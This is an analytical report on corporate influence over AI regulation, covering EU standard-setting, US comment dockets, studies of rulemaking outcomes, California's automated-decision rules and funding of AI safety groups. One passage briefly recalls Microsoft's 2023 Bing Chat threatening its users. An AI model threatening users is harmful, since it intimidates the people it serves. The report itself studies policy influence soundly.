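CEN and CENELEC reply that the measures are temporary, that they consulted the Annex III organisations, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. ETUC says the JTC 21 chair's plan for carrying out the measures takes the experts' concerns into account. A faster process can also help small organisations, because each extra year of meetings takes a larger share of their resources than of Microsoft's. The technical boards had already postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, which left fewer drafts to follow at once.

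By November 2025 the standards were at very different stages:

- **Quality management:** Working Group 2 had agreed on the text unanimously, and the public enquiry was to run until 22 January 2026.
- **Cybersecurity:** the Commission and the committee's leaders had a draft to preview before the enquiry.
- **Risk management:** experts were still working through requests to reconsider parts of the text.
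- **Datasets and bias:** the group hoped to have working drafts in December.

The standards most closely tied to discrimination were among the furthest behind. As of February 2026, the Commission had still not cited any standard for the AI Act in the Official Journal.

The delay also affected the law. In November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Such a link gives companies that want to avoid the rules a reason to let the standards run late. The high-risk duties now start in December 2027 at the earliest, so CEN and CENELEC could miss their target by some months and still finish in time.

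### The Ombudsman's inquiry

To get the missing information, Corporate Europe Observatory first asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2. The Commission answered in August that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations. But several Commission officials can log in to the platform where JTC 21 keeps its minutes. Such access may be legally different from holding the minutes, but the distinction does little to help outsiders who want to read them.

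On 16 July 2025, while waiting for that answer, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, relying on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the Court held that the Commission must monitor in detail how harmonised standards are made. In 2024 it held that these standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the process of writing them should therefore also be open and balanced.

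The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contained 13 questions for the Commission. She also asked to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. She noted that the Commission had denied responsibility for how the standards organisations work, which seemed hard to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

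In its reply of 12 February 2026, the Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process but argued that the 2024 ruling did not cover drafts and minutes. Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, wrote again in April. Her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, says that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts on inclusiveness, but that important transparency issues remained. The Court had not decided whether the public interest also covers minutes and lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June on what legal means the Commission had to require more openness and how it would handle requests for such documents.

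The European Ombudsman, Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), gives three reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards organisations accountable, it meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them, and it is working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations more transparent, and added a series of suggestions. Her office announced the result two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

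The Commission was right that it supervises the work more closely than its critics had implied. But the finding of no maladministration concerns the Commission's conduct and does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. CEN and CENELEC, as private organisations, were not the subject of the inquiry.

The Commission is free to ignore the suggestions, but it has an opportunity to act on them. In October 2026 it proposed changes to the standards system, which are meant to speed up standards development and give smaller companies more representation, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026).

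## Do firms gain by supplying more information than others?

In comments to US agencies on AI, firms do not supply more documented evidence than other groups. Civil society comments cite more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length. Firms probably gain more from information that only they hold, because they can decide how much of it officials and outside researchers see.

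### How excess information could control a rule

The idea of information capture comes from the American law professor Wendy Wagner. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, argues that a participant can dominate a rulemaking by sending far more information than its message needs. The process runs roughly like this:

1. An agency must consider the comments it receives, and a court can reject a rule if the agency leaves a significant comment unanswered.
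2. Courts generally hear only objections that someone raised during the comment period, in specific and documented form. A firm that might sue therefore has good reason to raise every objection it can think of.
3. Nobody limits the length of comments or charges the sender for the time officials spend reading them. Appeal courts, by contrast, limit the length of legal briefs.
4. To protect itself from lawsuits, the agency writes a long and technical rule, which makes the subject even harder to follow.
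5. Groups with little money drop out, sometimes midway, because they can't keep up and can't easily explain a dispute over technical details to their donors.
6. The agency now has a one-sided record and faces threats of litigation mainly from industry, so it gives way on some points.

Information capture can happen even to officials who want to resist the industry, and even when firms only mean to protect their right to sue. Older theories of capture, by contrast, assume that firms win officials over, for example with the prospect of a job.

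One of Wagner's examples is a 1990s Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on air pollution from chemical storage tanks, part of a larger package that involved more than 100 disputed issues. Twenty-two companies and industry associations commented on the tank provisions, compared with two public interest groups and four states or associations of state regulators. The final rule required only that a company employee look at a tank's seal once a year. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two 30-day extensions.

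Wagner suspects that the rule's opponents were too busy with other disputes to contest this one. That is plausible but a guess, because the EPA never explained why it was so lenient.

The theory fits some AI consultations better than others. Wagner expects the problem mainly in obscure technical rules, since well-publicised ones attract a better balance of participants. AI policy gets plenty of publicity. Many AI consultations are also requests for information, which may never lead to a rule that a firm could challenge, so firms have much less reason to fill the record with material for a lawsuit. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on reporting requirements for advanced models, which would have become binding, is closer to the cases Wagner describes.

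### Counting the sources in AI comments

Tran and colleagues tested part of the theory by counting the sources cited in the 2,664 comments left after filtering. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the citations and checked its output against 101 comments they had annotated by hand. About four in five of the citations it extracted were correct, and it missed between a tenth and a fifth of the real ones. The corpus contained 26,540 classified citations, more than half of them to websites.

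They then estimated how the number of citations depends on who wrote the comment. They used a negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts that vary a lot, and controlled for length. The model also allows for organisations that habitually cite a lot and for differences between dockets. Its main result amounts to a short formula (taking their logarithms as natural ones):

expected citations = 4.01 × group ratio × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

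At typical length the last term equals 1, so each group's expected number is 4.01 multiplied by its ratio.

| Commenter | Ratio to business | 95% confidence interval | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1 | reference group | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 | 8.6 |
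| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 | 9.6 |

Businesses clearly cite fewer sources than every other kind of organisation. Trade associations, government bodies, civil society and universities don't differ reliably from one another, so their order in the table means little. The expected numbers describe a typical commenter. The plain average across all comments is higher, at about ten, because a few comments cite very many sources.

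Wagner's theory is about volume, and controlling for length removes some of that volume, though the control makes sense for measuring how well people document what they write. According to the formula, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a business comment twice as long as a civil society comment would cite about as many sources.

Raw totals suggest that controlling for comment length does not mask a large business advantage, at least in research. Civil society comments cited 1,302 research works, more than business comments (748) and trade association comments (443) combined. University comments cited 1,146.

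Trade associations, which often represent these firms, cited legal sources at 3.3 times the rate of businesses and government sources at 2.3 times, but research at about the same rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write from experience and leave the documented legal argument to their associations. If so, comparing a firm's comment with a charity's understates what the industry as a whole submits. Including the associations doesn't reverse the result, however, because they didn't cite more than civil society overall.

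### Citing one's own work

A participant could also dominate the record by citing its own reports. More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study did so at least once, but 38 of them (5%) made 2,093 of the 3,817 self-citations (54.8%). Those 38 were thirteen civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Heavy self-citation therefore seems to be a habit of particular organisations rather than of industry.

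When citing their own staff's research, firms relied more on preprints (papers posted online before peer review) than civil society or universities did. Preprints made up 75 of firms' 117 such citations (64%), compared with 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues treat this as a lead for further study, which is about right given the small numbers. Posting preprints is normal in AI research, and 43.5% of the preprints that commenters cited later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Across all cited research, firms were no more likely than other groups to rely on preprints after adjusting for comment length and differences between organisations.

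Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support to the fear of information capture. Their data support that conclusion, but not their further suggestion that civil society groups act as "honest brokers", experts who widen officials' choices. They did not record which policies a comment favoured or how it used its sources, so their data cannot distinguish an honest broker from a group that cites thirty reports in support of a single demand.

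### What a citation count misses

The number of citations is a weak measure of how useful a comment is. A firm's own measurements may need no citation, yet help an official more than ten links to news articles. In a survey of 115 former EPA regulators that Tran and colleagues cite, respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. The count also leaves out reports attached to a comment, and a firm trying to overwhelm an agency with information might well put most of that information there.

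Private meetings are a bigger gap. Wagner explains that an agency tries to settle most of a rule before publishing the proposal, because a large change afterwards can force it to take comments again. Officials therefore talk early to the people who know the most and are most likely to sue, and courts generally don't require them to put those conversations on the public record. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared the formal comment process to Kabuki theatre, a stylised display of something that happens elsewhere.

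Firms may therefore have sent thinly documented comments on AI because they had already made their detailed case in person. Nobody has the records to test this, but it would be consistent with their heavy spending on lobbyists. The citation data weaken the claim that firms overwhelm AI dockets with documented evidence, but not the claim that officials depend on firms for information.

### Who controls the evidence

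A firm can gain by supplying less information when only it knows how its product behaves. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, argue that technology companies generate and control much of the data that outsiders would need to study their products. A company can keep unfavourable findings private, publish favourable ones, and fund academics who already agree with it. None of this requires fraud, and the academics can be sincere.

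Companies can also influence a study's results through its design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point to the different statistical standards in research on Meta's platforms. A Meta study of benefits to well-being accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, a fairly loose threshold. Collaborative studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election used stricter tests. One found that people who left the platform were 2.6% less likely to vote for Donald Trump, with a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the effect as not significant, although it would have passed the threshold in the well-being study.

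The correction is good practice, so the election studies were probably more careful. The inconsistency still matters, because a reader comparing the published conclusions would see a benefit and no harm.

Most of this evidence concerns social media, but *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives an example from AI. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. A report would have helped outside researchers but done little for Microsoft's reputation.

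A demand for strong evidence before any regulation favours companies if they hold much of the evidence. Casper and colleagues compare some of these demands to the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They also found that a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including a Meta vice president. A note later added to the article said that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them.

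People can ask for more evidence in good faith, and Casper and colleagues accept that those who ask for it are a varied group. They propose that governments start with rules that bring information out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) starts from the same imbalance but is warier of regulating at all. It warns that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public will turn for expertise to dominant technology companies, which have their own interests, and may end up with captured rules. This objection applies more strongly to detailed technical requirements than to disclosure rules, though companies would presumably try to shape both.

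### What policy experts noticed

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, gives the fullest account from people close to American AI policy, though its interviews are now almost three years old. In January and February 2024, the researchers interviewed 17 people, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed the interviewees a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

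| Form of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management, usually withholding | 9 |
| Information overload, the mechanism Wagner describes | 1 |

The one expert who raised information overload mentioned the many industry comments on the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In nine interviews, experts raised the opposite problem of companies disclosing too little, with examples such as OpenAI publishing less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Wei and colleagues also cite research on how academics often depend on companies' computing power to study large models. One expert said this dependence can favour research useful to the companies.

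The single mention probably understates how much complexity matters. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more than their opponents. The researchers counted this as agenda-setting, but it resembles Wagner's account of technical detail driving other groups out. The United States also had no general-purpose AI rules to enforce at the time, so firms had few binding proposals on which to submit excessive comments.

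Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about its influence. Seventeen interviews are enough to identify forms of influence but too few to measure how common each one is.

Later research has mostly looked at what companies do in public. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of major international AI events for signs of corporate influence. They identified 27 patterns of capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, and found techniques similar to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News articles can show that companies use a technique, but they over-represent conflict and are weak evidence of how often the technique works. Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines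 the US Senate's 2023–2024 hearings on AI oversight. Tran and colleagues cite both works as evidence that industry has a much larger advantage in the media and in congressional testimony than they found in written comments.

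## Do better-resourced participants get the final text changed?

Better-resourced participants get more of what they ask for in many American rulemakings, but their advantage is less consistent than the gaps in numbers of lobbyists and meetings suggest. In EU legislation, a large study found that business did worse than citizen groups. The findings differ partly because the studies examined different kinds of decisions and measured success from different starting points.

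### How researchers measure influence

Most researchers start with a draft, a final text and the comments sent in between. They record what each comment asks for and check whether the text moved in that direction. The crudest version records only whether the commenter wanted more or less regulation and whether the rule became stricter or more lenient. Preference attainment, a finer measure, puts requests and texts on a scale:

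score = distance from the draft to the participant's position − distance from the final text to that position

A positive score means the text moved closer to what the participant wanted. Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers report serious incidents within 10 days, and the final rule gives them 15.

| Participant | Asks for | Distance from draft | Distance from final rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
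| Trade association | 30 days | 20 | 15 | +5 |
| Start-up group | 15 days | 5 | 0 | +5 |
| Large developer | 10 days | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Consumer group | 3 days | 7 | 12 | −5 |

The trade association and the start-up group score the same, although the start-up group got everything it asked for and the association got only a quarter. The association may also have wanted 15 days and asked for 30 as a bargaining position. The large developer appears to have lost, but it may have persuaded officials to drop a three-day deadline before they published the draft.

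These scores don't show why the deadline moved. The agency's staff may have realised that they couldn't process reports any faster, or the White House may have told agencies to lengthen their deadlines. In either case, the start-up group would have a perfect match without having influenced anyone.

Whether a participant gained also depends on the starting point for comparison. If no reporting duty existed before and the trade association wanted none, it gained compared with the draft but lost compared with the old law.

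Matches also arise because draft rules change a great deal anyway. Leahey found that only one-third of proposed obligations survive to the final rule (*Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*). Using a different method, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) put the survival rate at 57% in *DOCKET*, a study of 42.3 million comments to 44 US agencies. At either rate, someone who asks for a provision to change has a good chance of seeing it change. A researcher therefore needs to know whether provisions that drew comments changed more than those that didn't.

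Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) used language models to extract 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 EPA rulemakings and match comments to them. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But the difference was smaller among obligations within the same rulemaking, and could have been due to chance. Rulemakings that attract many comments may change more overall.

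The EPA revised more than 6,300 obligations, but Fan and Yao could match comments to only 684 obligations. At least 89% of the revised obligations therefore had no matched comment. The matched count probably understates the reach of comments, because the analysis included few attachments. More than half of all comments to the EPA arrive only as attachments, which organisations often use, but attachments made up just 1,634 of the 70,075 comments analysed.

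### Evidence that business does better

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes in more than 30 US rules between 1994 and 2001. It found that business comments influenced the final rules and other comments did not, and that business influence grew with business's share of the comments.

Yackee and Yackee's result contradicted earlier work, such as Marissa Golden's 1998 study of eleven rules at three agencies. Tran and colleagues list Golden's study among the early ones that found little evidence of disproportionate business influence. Her sample was too small to rule out a moderate advantage, so the later study deserves more weight. But Yackee and Yackee looked mostly at labour and transport rules that few people outside the affected industries had noticed, and their result may not apply to a prominent AI rule.

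In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) compared richer and poorer organisations of the same type. This isolates the effect of money better than comparing business with everyone else, because firms also differ from charities in what they want and know. They collected 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, and matched 52,672 of them to organisations whose wealth they could find.

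Wealthier organizations were more likely to comment. Non-profits that commented had average assets of about $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that didn't. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, versus 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits.

Carpenter and colleagues measured success by counting the words in phrases of at least ten words that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Richer banks and listed companies had more of their wording in the final rules. The pattern was less clear for non-profits, and organisations with more members did no better than those with fewer.

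Expertise probably explains the link between wealth and success. Richer companies wrote more technical comments, and each additional legal citation went with about 14 more words of shared text. Campaign donations and lobbying budgets explained little of the link. This is fairly good news for groups with specialist knowledge but little money. Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group, wrote one of the five highest-scoring comments. It wanted a rule on banks' investments to cover those of their top employees too, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, made the change.

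The measure has two weaknesses that could exaggerate these results. A long comment contains more phrases that can match and more technical terms to count, so length alone would produce some of the correlation. Carpenter and colleagues also included the preamble, the part of a final rule where the agency explains its reasons and answers comments, and an agency can repeat a company's words there to reject them. The researchers checked the highest-scoring comments and found real changes to the rules, but these comments may not be typical.

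Other research on the SEC is split. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which organisations that spent more on lobbying were more likely to have the SEC mention them by name. They also cite a 2020 study by a member of their team, Steven Rashin, who examined thousands of comments and found no correlation between an organisation's resources and its ability to secure changes.

Spangher and colleagues interpret the subjects commenters write about as support for Wendy Wagner's theory of information capture. Industry devoted 63% of its claims to economic costs and law firms devoted 67% of theirs to legal questions, both of which agencies have to address, while individuals spread theirs across many subjects. This supports only the first half of the theory, that firms write in the terms officials use. It doesn't establish that officials then do what firms want.

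### Contact before a draft exists

All the studies above start from a published draft, so they miss any influence on the draft itself. Agencies settle much of a rule before they publish the draft, and the law professors Sant'Ambrogio and Staszewski argue that agencies also tend to be most open to alternatives at that stage.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) follows the EPA's standards for toxic air pollution from before the proposals until after the final rules. The study covers ninety rulemakings, according to a review in Jotwell, an online law journal. Before each proposal, industry averaged 84 informal contacts with the EPA and public interest groups averaged 0.7. Most of the changes the EPA made after taking comments weakened the rules.

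The contact count is strong evidence of unequal access, but it doesn't show what the contacts achieved. The EPA needed emissions data from the plants it was about to regulate, so some of the 84 contacts were probably requests from officials rather than lobbying. Still, a public interest group that first sees a rule when it is published has to argue against choices that the EPA and industry may have discussed for years.

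Kimberly Krawiec's *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (2013) found a similar gap in financial regulation. It examined the Volcker rule, which restricts banks from trading for their own profit. Krawiec read roughly 8,000 letters that a council of regulators received before it wrote a study on the rule. She also used five federal bodies' logs of meetings held before the rule was formally proposed. Agencies don't normally have to publish such logs, but the Dodd-Frank reforms had led them to do so.

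More than 7,000 of the letters were form letters or slight variations on them, according to Better Markets' *Duke Law School's Kim Krawiec and the Sausage Making of Financial Reform*. *Dodd-Frank By The Numbers* (2011) reports that the other letters from the public averaged 86 words. They generally urged regulators to enforce the rule without suggesting how to interpret it. One read, "Reinstate the Volcker Rule!" The financial industry sent long letters with detailed data and dominated the meetings.

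The statute already required a Volcker rule, so officials could not use letters that simply supported having one. They had to decide what counted as trading for a bank's own profit, and banks were almost the only ones who wrote about that. Krawiec studied who took part and their capacity to do so, but did not trace how far the meetings changed the wording. Jotwell's review nonetheless lists her article among studies that find a systematic bias towards regulated firms.

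Studies of comments probably understate the influence of whoever met officials first, which in the two cases above was industry. A company that gets its wording into the draft has nothing left to ask for, so if the draft survives, the usual measures show it as having no influence.

### Existing policy as an advantage

Baumgartner and colleagues found little connection between money and success in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009). They took a random sample of 98 issues on which people were lobbying in Washington, interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials, and followed the issues for four years. Policy did not change on most of the issues, and resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

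One reason is that rich and poor organisations often lobby on the same side. For example, a drug company and a patients' charity may both want a treatment approved, so the charity shares in the company's success. Another reason is that existing policy reflects earlier contests. If business won those, it now only has to prevent change, and a study of new lobbying will miss the advantage it already has.

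The book covers many kinds of policy, not only agency rules, which limits the comparison. Congress can drop a bill without explanation, whereas an agency that has published a proposal usually intends to finish it. It is therefore harder for a company to block a proposed rule than a bill.

In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) recorded the positions of more than a thousand non-state actors on EU legislative proposals and found that business was less successful overall than citizen groups. Business could still protect its interests when groups disagreed little or when the European Parliament had a restricted role.

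The choice of starting point helps to explain this. Dür and colleagues compared the outcome with the policy that would have applied if the proposal had failed. The European Commission mostly proposes new protections, and companies often prefer the existing law. When a weakened proposal passes, business is therefore worse off than under the old law, even if lobbyists got half the text removed. Yackee and Yackee compared final rules with drafts, so they would have recorded the same outcome as a business success.

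A comparison with the old law is better for judging whether business can stop regulation, while one with the draft is better for judging who shapes the details. In their later book, *The Political Influence of Business in the European Union*, Dür and colleagues conclude more cautiously that business is no more influential than other interests.

Dür and colleagues' argument implies that business should do better in technical standards than it does in legislation. The Parliament has no part in drafting in JTC 21, and few people outside the committee follow the work.

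### Public attention and business unity

Public attention seems to weaken the business advantage, mainly by bringing in opponents. But the Volcker rule was well known, and the public still sent officials almost nothing they could use to write it. Attention helps most when some of the people it attracts can propose specific wording.

Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* looked at US rules with large economic effects. Agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. They agreed to more than half the requests for clearer language, but to significantly fewer of the requests for policy changes. Counting successful requests can therefore overstate the influence of a participant that mostly asked for clearer definitions.

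Fan and Yao found a hint of the same pattern among organisations. Among obligations that drew at least five commenters, organisations rather than individuals sent most of the comments on 87% of those where the EPA only edited the wording, compared with 57% of those where it changed what companies must do. This evidence is weak because it rests on 15 edited obligations, and because Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title who had sent it. Under a stricter way of guessing, organisations sent most of the comments on only four obligations.

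Business also does better when it is united. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that the White House budget office reviewed before publication. They found that regulations were more likely to change during the review when only business groups had lobbied, but found no such effect when only public interest groups had. They also argue that lobbying works best when different groups agree. Their case studies suggest that groups sometimes got the content they asked for, though a change during review isn't necessarily one that business wanted.

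When businesses disagree, the richer ones may win. Carpenter and colleagues describe how the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, limited the fees that large banks charge shops for debit card payments. Small banks were exempt but feared that the limit would lower their own fees too. Their association asked for a rule requiring separate rates for exempt banks, but the Federal Reserve did not adopt one. Officials had met individually with several of the largest banks and with none of the small ones.

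AI companies are divided on some subjects, such as export controls, and more united on others, such as replacing state laws with federal ones. One would expect them to be more successful where they are more united.

### Citations and mass campaigns

Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) gives good reason not to treat an agency's mention of a comment as a sign of influence, as some studies do. Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked changes in the binding text separately from the agencies' discussion of comments. As Tran and colleagues report, about two-thirds of the citations to comments came with no change to the binding text.

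Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. If so, they may cite a wealthy company frequently in a preamble more because it could sue than because its comments persuaded them.

Spangher and colleagues also distinguished between acknowledging a comment and changing the rule. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Of the comments matched to provisions that agencies had modified, agencies took wording directly from 10.8% and adopted the substance of another 11.8% in different words. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

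These figures cover only comments about text that changed, so they are not success rates for comments in general. They also pool all kinds of commenters, so we can't tell from them whether richer ones did better. Language models made the judgements, and people who checked a sample of the supposed direct borrowings confirmed 80% of them.

Submitting large numbers of comments seems to have little effect on the final text. In a mass-comment campaign, an organisation gives its supporters a template letter to send, sometimes generating hundreds of thousands of comments. Tran and colleagues cite *Lost in the Flood?* (Balla and colleagues, 2022), a study of how agencies respond to these campaigns, for the conclusion that mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules. Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence*, which combined hand-coding of a random sample of rules with computer analysis of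 the texts, also found little evidence that campaigns make lobbying more successful. It did find that coalitions with the support of more members of Congress were more successful.

Agencies have a legal reason to discount template letters, since a thousand copies of an argument require the same reply as one. But a campaign can have other purposes, such as recruiting members or attracting Congress's attention. Carpenter and colleagues note that campaign sponsors usually also send a technical comment of their own. A sponsor may therefore succeed through that comment even if the template letters have no effect.

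### California's rules on automated decisions

Nobody can yet repeat these studies on a large scale for American AI rules, because many of the consultations have not produced a regulation. However, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) has completed rules on automated decision-making technology, meaning software that makes decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to.

According to the CPPA's official timeline, the agency first asked for comments in February 2023 and held three public sessions on early drafts in May 2024. It published the formal proposal in November 2024, revised it in May 2025 and adopted the final text on 24 July. A state office approved the rules in September. Outsiders therefore had a public opportunity to take part well before the formal proposal, which is unusual among the cases above.

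Technology companies and business groups wanted narrower rules, objecting that the definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) covered too many ordinary tools and that a privacy agency was trying to regulate AI and advertising in general. Consumer and labour groups wanted to keep the broad definition and people's right to opt out. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* describes heavy lobbying from both sides.

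The proposed definition covered software that replaces a human decision and software that substantially facilitates one. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* (2025) reports that the CPPA narrowed it in May 2025 after broad criticism. The table also includes the cybersecurity audits that the CPPA regulated in the same package.

| Provision | Proposal, November 2024 | Final rules, 2025 |
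|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Replaces or substantially facilitates human decisions | Replaces or substantially replaces human decisions |
| Behavioural advertising | Triggers duties on automated decisions | No longer a trigger |
| Artificial intelligence | Named in the provisions on automated decisions | References removed |
| Cybersecurity audits | No phasing by company size | First deadlines from April 2028 to April 2030, largest companies first |

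All four changes went in the direction business wanted. The first matters most in practice. If a recruiter uses software to rank applicants but makes a genuine decision about each one, the company can now argue that the software doesn't replace human judgement. Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objected to this change in particular because it narrowed the right to opt out. The advertising change mostly helped technology companies, but the phased audits helped smaller businesses more, since companies with revenue above $100 million have to complete them first.

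Comments in the last round changed nothing. Seventy organisations and individuals sent the CPPA 575 pages of comments in May and June 2025, and its lawyer told the board that no further changes were necessary. The important concessions had come a month earlier, so a study of this round alone would find that nobody had any influence.

The CPPA also faced pressure other than lobbying to narrow its text. Governor Gavin Newsom, who appoints two of the agency's five board members, urged it not to stifle AI innovation. Companies may have encouraged him, but he had his own reasons to protect an industry that pays a lot of tax in California. One board member, Alastair Mactaggart, who had helped write the state's privacy law, voted against opening the formal rulemaking because he thought the draft went too far. The agency also had to publish an estimate of what the rules would cost the state's economy.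 As with the EU's code for general-purpose AI, it is impossible to tell from the drafts alone how much each of these causes mattered.

Consumer groups got less than the proposal offered but more than they had under the previous law. From January 2027, companies that use the software for significant decisions must comply with the new duties, and consumers get rights to information and to opt out. Companies must also assess the risks before they start. This would probably count as a partial success for consumer groups under Dür and colleagues' method, but as a success for business under Yackee and Yackee's.

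The CPPA has published the comments along with its summaries and responses. Researchers could code each request in these documents and test whether companies succeeded more often than consumer groups that asked for equally large changes.

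## Are safety-focused groups at a greater disadvantage than other civil society groups?

The largest AI companies badly outmatch safety-focused groups, but most other civil society groups are no better off. Safety-focused groups are civil society organisations mainly concerned with severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI, such as AI-designed pathogens or systems that escape human control. They have less formal standing in European standard-setting than consumer and labour bodies. But they can usually spend more time on AI than a rights group of the same size, and they have probably had more success with rules for the most capable models.

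### The groups and their donors

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity that also works in Brussels, is best known for its 2023 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco combines research with policy work, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies in Washington. The Future Society works in both the US and Europe. In Britain, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises officials on extreme risks, and ControlAI campaigns among members of Parliament.

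Encode is harder to classify because it began in 2020 as a youth campaign on a civil rights issue, opposing a California measure on the use of algorithms in pretrial detention, and later turned to laws on the most capable AI models.

| Group | Staff, roughly | Annual budget, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | a few dozen | probably above $10 million, including grants to others |
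| Center for AI Safety | a few dozen | around $10 million or less |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 20 to 30 | several million dollars |
| The Future Society | 10 to 20 | low millions |
| Encode | three full-time in 2025 | around $1 million or less |

These estimates are for 2024 and 2025, and some of the groups have probably grown since, so only the orders of magnitude are reliable. Rights groups such as EDRi and the Center for Democracy and Technology have figures of a similar order.

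However, safety-focused groups get their money from fewer people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has put several hundred million dollars into reducing risks from AI, much of it for technical research rather than policy, and has been a major funder of the Center for AI Safety. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) depends heavily on a single 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. The gift was nominally worth about $665 million, although FLI could hardly have sold it all at that price.

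Safety-focused groups rely on very few donors, which is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund stopped paying grants. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million from FTX, and the bankrupt company's administrators later went to court to seek information about those payments.

Rights groups have a similar problem. The Open Society Foundations, one of their main funders in Europe, announced deep cuts to its EU work in 2023. The Annex III organisations get steadier funding from the EU, but this makes them dependent on the institution they are trying to influence.

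### Presence in consultations

Published counts of consultation replies don't separate safety-focused groups from the rest of civil society, so nobody can say how often they reply compared with, for example, disability charities. The main safety-focused groups do take part. FLI and ARI both answered the White House's request for views on the AI Action Plan, and FLI helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

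Safety-focused groups are at a greater disadvantage in JTC 21, the European committee that writes the AI Act's standards. No Annex III organisation represents concerns about severe AI risk, so these groups lack the recognised role and EU funding that consumer and labour bodies have. A trade union federation also has national affiliates that can join national standards bodies, while most safety-focused groups have few or no members. This matters less because JTC 21 mainly writes standards for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The duties on general-purpose models, which these groups care about most, went into the code of practice.

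Britain has offered them fewer openings. It has no general AI law, and its largest recent AI consultation was about copyright.

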